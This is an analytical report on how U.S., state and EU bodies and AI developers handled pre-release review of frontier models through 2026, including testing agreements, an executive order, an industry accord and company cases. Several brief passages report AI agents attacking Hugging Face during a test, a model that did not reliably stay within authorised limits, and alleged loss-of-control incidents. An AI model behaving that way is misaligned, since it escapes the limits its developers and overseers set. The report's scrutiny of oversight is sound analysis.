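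By May 5, 2026, the institute had become CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its two earlier agreements, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow evaluations before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part in them. Developers often supply versions of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased.

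The agreements outlasted President Biden's executive order, but the reviewer's superiors changed the purpose of the testing between the two announcements. In 2024 the institute wanted to study safety risks and ways to reduce them, and it presented the work as building on Biden's order and the 2023 commitments. In 2026 CAISI stressed national security and the state of international competition in AI. It had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

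Neither announcement mentions a power to delay a release, a duty to publish results or a way to end an agreement. In 2026 CAISI wrote of "voluntary product improvements", which implies that the developer decides what to fix. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of security improvements they made after tests by CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts are useful, but a company that chooses what to publish can leave out the findings it did not act on.

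### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The White House order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The process was to include a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. (The order is unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model or does both.) Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will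 get it early. The order contains no procedure for a developer that never asks for an assessment.

Because the test is secret, outsiders cannot check whether a given model should have gone through review. A threshold based on computing power, like those in California and the European Union, is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of what a model can do.

The government's access lasts "up to 30 days", so a single day would be within the terms. The order counts this period back from the date on which the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", so it ends earlier than many news reports suggest. CBS News, for example, described it as 30 days before release. Suppose a developer plans a limited preview for March 31 and general availability for May 1. Government access could begin on March 1, and the order provides for no second review before May 1, even if the preview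 reveals a new danger. An advantage of the early date is that officials can see the model before any customer does.

An earlier draft allowed a much longer period of access, up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's comparison of the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to the draft, which Politico published on May 22 after Trump had called off a planned signing. The signed order also added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, which matters because CAISI belongs to that department.

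The law scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein defended the draft but acknowledged in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that a company that took part would launch later than one that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model in the queue, citing Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, reviewers who used all 90 days would have about six models on hand at any time, and reviewers who used 30 days would have about two. The shorter window delays developers less and so gives them less reason to skip the review, but it also gives testers less time to find problems.

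Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein took the same clause in the draft to mean that the order was "explicitly barred from becoming a licensing regime". This seems too strong, because the clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence but does not take away their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used such powers to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. A developer that believed officials had imposed preclearance also could not sue under the order.

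### What is known of the August framework

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, according to a White House official, the framework the order called for was ready by the August 1 deadline. Officials briefed more than ten companies on August 4. The text is unpublished, and the only accounts of it come from officials and people who attended the briefing.

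*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account. It reports a review period of up to 30 days that applied only to closed models. Two attendees confirmed that officials would not, for now, ask for tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The June order contains no such exception. Exempting open-weight models leaves out the releases that are hardest to reverse, since a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It was unclear whether the text was final, because attendees were still discussing another meeting.

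Other terms are less certain. Semafor expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way. A month earlier, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad. No published text confirms that these points reached the final version.

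Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore cannot tell a company that skipped the review from one that passed it quietly, so the chance of detecting a skipped review in the repeated game is low. Companies that officials did not brief must also decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

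In 高's report, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the arrangement a "soft compliance" system. In her view, companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The framework's wording could not confirm or refute this view, which concerns the government's power over the companies.

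### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main clauses, which set out four layers of control:

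- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models breaking into systems on their own.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

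The accord covers more dangers than the June order and applies while a company is still training a model. But none of these clauses is tied to a release. The auditor assesses the company's controls and does not decide whether a model is safe enough to launch. If the monitoring detected a dangerous capability, the auditor could find that it had worked perfectly, and the company would still decide what to do about the capability. The four layers also give government testers no role.

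Each company can choose its own auditor and testing method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. The accord also carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

Still, the signatories described the controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not anyone required them. They also accepted that it might make sense to write the steps into law later. This language is evidence of acceptance in Perry and Tucker's sense, and it is much more favorable than OpenAI's public comments on the government's request about GPT-5.6. Developers seem more willing to accept an auditor they hire than an official who decides which customers they can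 serve, which is understandable because they can replace the auditor.

The companies agreed to deadlines under the accord on December 3, when they met with officials from the administration's AI task force. SpaceX attended along with five of the original signatories. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they would put internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), relaying Semafor, still called the accord nonbinding.

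The deadlines make some breaches easier to see. From January 1, 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would suggest that it hasn't hired one. The promise about the board meeting is weaker, because a company that tried to arrange one and failed would still have kept it. The reported deadlines also cover only hiring an auditor, not completing an audit.

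The current American texts do not all cover the same companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, but NIST's two announcements name neither of them as a party to a testing agreement.

### Binding law in the states and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

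SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise in the framework can become enforceable, but only if it is specific. If a company commits in its framework to having a named institute test every new model, skipping the test could break the law. The attorney general could not enforce a promise as loose as "may engage". A company can also withdraw a specific promise by publishing the changed framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

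New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise relies on published frameworks and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law, barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that version did not require developers to get anyone's permission to launch. Illinois's SB 315 gives outsiders a firmer role through yearly audits, but the audits are not timed to launches.

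The EU AI Act gives a public authority the most power over a model. Developers must notify the European Commission of any model that poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must also evaluate these models and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

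None of these laws requires an outsider's consent before release. The Commission's role comes closest to this, but a developer can launch in Europe if the Commission has not reacted by launch day, whereas a licensing law would require the developer to wait for approval.

| Text | Who is consulted | When | Does a refusal stop release? | Are results published? | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
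| White House commitments, 2023 | Outside experts chosen by the company | For major public releases | No | Yes, in company reports | No exit procedure; meant to last until regulation |
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Governments | Before and after deployment | No | No firm duty | No exit procedure |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Evaluators or governments, "as appropriate" | Before deployment and later | No; the company applies its own thresholds | Partly, with exceptions for sensitive details | No exit procedure |
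| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI and other agencies | Before and after release | No such power announced | No such duty announced | No procedure announced |
| Executive order, June 2026 | NSA and other agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | No | No duty | Taking part is voluntary |
| Framework, August 2026 (as reported) | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release; closed models only | No such power reported | No duty | Taking part is voluntary |
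| White House accord, September 2026 | Auditor chosen by the company | During training and deployment | No | No duty | No procedure or penalty reported |
| California SB 53 | Third parties, as the company's framework provides | Report due at or before deployment | No | In summary | Cannot opt out, but can amend its framework |
| New York RAISE Act | No outsider whose consent is needed | No approval step before release | No | The safety framework is | Cannot opt out |
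| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028 | No | The safety framework is | Cannot opt out |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Notice once a model meets the threshold; evaluation at any time | Not by default, but the Commission can act to restrict or withdraw a model | No general duty to publish evaluations | Only by leaving the EU market |

### Bills that would require consent

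The American AI Security Act would go further than any text in the table by tying deployment to the NSA's recommendations. This would give the NSA a veto if it could recommend against release altogether. If it could ask only for particular repairs, a developer that made them could launch even if officials still preferred a delay.

Congress is also considering the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The Center for American Progress calls both bills early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the president's power over them. It wants Congress to consider letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The government could then stop a release, as in Europe, but developers would not need permission for every launch.

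The leading developers want different things from Congress. According to 高, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and giving the government power to block high-risk deployments. OpenAI wants a single national standard that would replace state laws. Google has proposed an industry-backed independent body, supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits.

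## Cases inside companies: when leaders met a reviewer they could override

A developer that has promised to consult an outside reviewer can usually still launch after the reviewer objects. The promise matters most when its leaders want to launch and the reviewer doesn't agree or hasn't finished. Few such cases are public, and the people involved often dispute what happened.

### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

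The fullest early case is the Deployment Safety Board, a review board that OpenAI shared with its main investor, Microsoft. Microsoft (2023) described the board to the British government, which had asked AI companies for their safety policies. The two companies set up its procedures in 2021, before any outside commitment required them. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and they used the process for GPT-4, among other models.

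Each company was an outsider to the other, but both expected to earn money from the models, so the board was a weaker check than an evaluator with no stake in the launch would have been.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, who did not know they were using an unreleased model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an investigation in *The New Yorker* by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. If so, OpenAI's advice did not stop Microsoft, and the board had no means of doing so.

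The public first heard of the test in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared, the company confirmed that Bing had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Microsoft's confirmation is the best evidence in the case, because the company had no reason to invent a breach of its own procedure.

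OpenAI's directors had also learned of the test late. Keach Hagey reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in March 2025 that one director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a board meeting, which Altman had attended without mentioning the test. Windows Central repeated the detail about Altman.

Hagey gave two more accounts of what Altman said about the safety board. In the winter of 2022, he told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. In 2023, he told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, did not need the safety board's review. When she asked the company's top lawyer, he denied having said so.

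These accounts don't establish that Altman meant to mislead anyone, since he may have misunderstood what others told him. Some of their sources also had reasons to think badly of him. *The New Yorker* drew on memos by Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and by Amodei, who now runs a rival company. But in both of Hagey's accounts, someone could check at the time what Altman had said, against the board's documents or with the lawyer.

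In November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees and investors revolted, and he returned within days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against him, left the board. In 2024 Toner said publicly that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. The new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that concerns about product safety or security were not the reason for it.

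Even if Taylor is right about the reason, the episode shows that directors with the legal power to remove a chief executive could not make the removal last. A manager at OpenAI who considered enforcing a safety review against Altman after 2023 would have known this.

OpenAI had promised the White House in 2023 that it would test new models. In spring 2024, as it prepared to launch GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o), members of its safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three anonymous sources cited by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reported that the team had less than a week for the tests. It also quoted OpenAI's reply that the launch had been stressful for the team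 but that the company had not cut corners.

These tests were OpenAI's own, so the company did not bypass an outside reviewer. But managers can put the same pressure on an outside test by setting the release date first and giving the reviewer whatever time remains, and the company can still truthfully say that the review took place.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul commitments

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without publishing a report on its safety tests. Under the Seoul commitments, Google had agreed to be open about whether and how outsiders took part in such tests. A Google manager told TechCrunch in early April that the company had not published a model card, a short report on the model, because it considered the release "experimental". The public could already use the model. Google published a model card in mid-April and added more detail later that month.

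This case came to light without a leak because anyone could see that the report was missing. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google told *TIME* that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked the model. But according to the magazine, Google gave UK AISI the model only after releasing it in March.

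By the definition used here, Google bypassed UK AISI, because it consulted the institute too late to affect the launch. It is less clear whether Google also broke the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide how far to involve governments and set no deadline for publishing a report. The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the missing report than about the late test.

If a public release doesn't count as a release until the company removes the "experimental" label, the company decides when its promise begins to apply. Google faced criticism but no penalty. The letter came five months after the launch, when it was no longer realistic to demand that Google withdraw the model.

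### Restraint without an outsider

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work they could have continued. They also changed or interpreted their own rules as they went, and outsiders had little part in these decisions.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company made the change openly and needed nobody's consent to do so.

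The revised position resembles Bicchieri's conditional preference, since Anthropic's willingness to stop now depends on where its rivals stand. It also removes the pledge in a close race, when managers would be most tempted to ignore it. One could defend the change as more honest than retaining a promise the company expected to break. But customers and officials who had relied on the old pledge could not hold Anthropic to it.

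Putting such promises into a legally required document might make them harder to withdraw. But Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger named earlier as thezvi, worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can submit one document for the law and keep another for its real decisions. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

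In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The public learned of the decision on September 28 from a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, which Reuters relayed.

Here an internal review led to a costly delay, which is better evidence that the review works than a test that finds nothing. It doesn't show that OpenAI would obey an outsider, because nobody reported that an outsider had asked for the delay. The reports also don't show that any senior manager wanted to launch anyway. OpenAI's leaders may have had commercial reasons to agree with the safety staff, since its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July and another public failure would have been expensive.

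### The embedded evaluators

After the Hugging Face attack, the leaders of both companies promised outsiders much more access. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

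The argument for such access is that tests of a finished model come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. The Hugging Face attack happened during development, so a test shortly before launch could not have caught it.

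Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Accenture may do competent work, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome finding than a non-profit does.

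On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, among other qualities, and says they should not hold equity in the company they assess. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is at the highest level.

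These terms improved on earlier ones. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the report itself. Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

On November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new access, METR publicly disagreed with the company, as a credible reviewer must be able to do. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

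Readers still have to take parts of the same review on trust, because Anthropic could redact non-public information, though METR described the redactions that mattered to its conclusions. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, observed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. The review also came more than three months after the date of the models it covered, too late to hold them back, though it could inform later decisions.

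OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed of these agreements. Six Apollo staff will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's controls. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold material for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

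| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Tools roughly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors | Material on agreed questions, for specific models and periods |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others |
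| Publication | Anthropic has given up the right to block it | Apollo can publish its own conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Power to stop a release | None reported | None reported |

Apollo's staff also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can disclose the refusal. This is useful because readers could learn something from repeated refusals, but they would still lack the withheld information.

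The other three assessments at OpenAI are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's project looked much like contract work. He welcomed the overall programme but concluded that it fell short of what Altman had pledged.

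Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

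OpenAI's explanation for the programme may matter as much as its terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which asks for much less than employee-like access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's September pledge. If people come to judge the programme by the accord, OpenAI will have kept its word and the stronger promise will have lapsed without anyone withdrawing it, which Chafetz and Pozen would call decomposition.

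By December, the pledges had produced real access at both companies, with broader terms at Anthropic. Mowshowitz judged that neither company had fully delivered what it promised, partly because employee-like access exposes intellectual property and is expensive to arrange. OpenAI's arrangement is too new to judge by results, since Apollo's four months would run until mid-March 2027 even if its team had started on the day of the announcement.

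### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company had moved the start of *pre-training*, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. According to Tech Trenches, it was also holding back general release of some newer models until it had better filters against misuse.

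Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to better align it with human values. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

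No outsider had requested the delay or could end it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the delay and Anthropic's other voluntary measures as experiments, so he had not promised to repeat them. Under another of these measures, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic itself decides which research the rule covers.

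Tech Trenches doubted that outsiders could verify the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and would see training begin. But the blog found some support for it in a filing to investors on October 26, before Anthropic's shares began trading. In that filing, Anthropic had already disclosed that it had recently delayed pre-training a model for more than a month. The filing is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in it could bring legal liability. METR's staff could also check the start date if their access extends to training schedules.

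The filing weakens the suggestion that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, but it does not show that the delay was costly. Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches acknowledged that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) used the delay to argue for a law. He wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use, as well as releases, when the risk is unacceptable, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for less. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, described a draft bill the company had circulated in October that would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model,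 and only if it showed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Neither Amodei's essay nor the draft committed Anthropic to obeying an outsider before such a law exists.

### Which cases come to light

How each case became public affects how much we can learn from it. Anyone could see at once that the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was missing, while the test in India stayed hidden for about a year and a half and came out only because a former employee spoke. Reporters learned of the hurried GPT-4o tests from people who feared retaliation. Lawsuits may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Those are allegations, and they concern the behaviour of models more than skipped reviews.

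Companies announce their own restraint when it reflects well on them, but a manager's quiet decision to give testers another two weeks goes unreported, as does a decision to skip a test unless somebody discloses it. The public record therefore misses both kinds of case, and nobody knows in what proportion.

Suppose that companies owed 100 reviews and skipped 10 of them. If the public learned of half the skipped reviews and 3 of the 90 completed ones, it would know of five breaches and three proper reviews. The counts would be the same if companies had skipped 60 reviews and the public learned of only five of those, along with 3 of the 40 completed ones. No one could tell from these eight cases whether companies had skipped 10 percent of reviews or 60 percent. To estimate the rate, a researcher would have to start from a full list of releases and look for evidence of a review in each, which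 is possible for public launches but not for models that companies use only internally.

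## How Washington and the developers handled releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided by itself who could use its most dangerous model. By September, OpenAI was showing its new flagship to the government before launch, and its chief executive described this as routine. Congress had passed no law requiring it. Officials had relied on requests, on an executive order that disclaims any licensing power and, in one case, on export controls. People still disagree about how freely the companies cooperated.

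### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Income Magazine, a Romanian outlet relaying CNBC, reported that until the summer OpenAI and Anthropic themselves chose which partners, agencies and large customers could use their best systems. Restricting a risky model to a short list of users therefore began as a developer's own precaution, and the government later took an interest in who was on the list.

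Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. Around the beginning of March, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company by declaring it a "supply chain risk". After Mythos, Axios reported, officials started drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation. On May 1, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described the White House as treating Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity. In late April, officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing new models. Under one plan, a working group of executives and officials would have designed the oversight process.

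On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had phoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it. He reportedly relayed an industry worry that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation".

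A single call from someone outside the formal process thus stopped a review system that several departments had prepared. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed, and days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's own movement had asked for mandatory testing. Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony.

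The cancellation probably did more harm by unsettling developers' expectations than by delaying the order twelve days. Developers had just watched a settled policy get dropped in a morning, so they had little reason to treat the next one as settled. The delay does not explain the confusion that followed. The order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a framework. If Trump had signed on May 21 with the same allowance, the deadline would have been July 20, and officials could still have been without a framework when they dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI in June.

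### The export controls of June 12

Ten days after the order, the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market using export controls rather than the order. One of them, Fable 5, had been open to the public for only a few days. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that an urgent warning from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, set off a scramble in the White House that led to the takedown on the night of Friday, June 12. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Amazon had taken its concerns to Bessent, and Lutnick signed the letter imposing the controls.

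The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and a related but more restricted model, Mythos 5, though in practice they cut off everyone. Anthropic disputed the order but took both models offline, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

Anthropic was still negotiating over safeguards on June 26. It relaunched Fable 5 a few days before July 8, according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for at least two weeks but less than four, while the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the model's security.

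The government had used a legally enforceable veto after a launch, not the voluntary review that Trump had just ordered. The order neither protects companies that complete the review from later export controls nor exposes companies that skip it to them. Still, every other developer could now see that the government could remove a model from sale within days, and their managers probably considered this when officials next made a request.

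It was also unclear who in the government had made the decision. The Treasury does not oversee AI testing, yet Bessent received Amazon's warning. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Lutnick had been out of favour, by some accounts, and the letter restored his standing. "He's fixing a problem," a senior official told Axios. An official who gains influence by intervening has a reason to intervene again, whatever the next model is like.

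Meanwhile, several of the people who understood the subject were leaving. Sacks had stepped back, his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, and Cairncross's head of policy was about to go. The June 18 issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which the White House opposed regulation but shaped the industry case by case without stating any rules.

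### GPT-5.6

By June 26, OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the number of partners to about 20.

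On Wednesday, June 24, Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The White House's request became public the next day. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed in general. The source said that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure a company with such a model had adequate safeguards.

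In his memo to staff that day, Altman described approval "customer by customer" and said he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

The limited preview opened on June 26. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the customers. Altman's memo and Axios both described the government as approving the participants, while OpenAI said publicly only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. According to Roytburg and Nolan, the company also said that it supplied names and officials gave feedback. Whether that feedback was a veto or only advice depends on whether OpenAI dropped every name officials disliked. None of these accounts identifies a customer that officials turned down, so they do not show how much power the government had over the list.

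OpenAI presented its agreement as a bargain, calling the preview a short-term step and the strongest path to wider availability. It wanted to work with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". It said officials supported a broad launch unless further testing raised concerns. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. OpenAI placed the model below the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules.

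CAISI did the additional testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions and that they stayed in the city. On Tuesday, July 7, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". Late that night OpenAI announced a public launch for Thursday, July 9, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the launch went ahead as planned.

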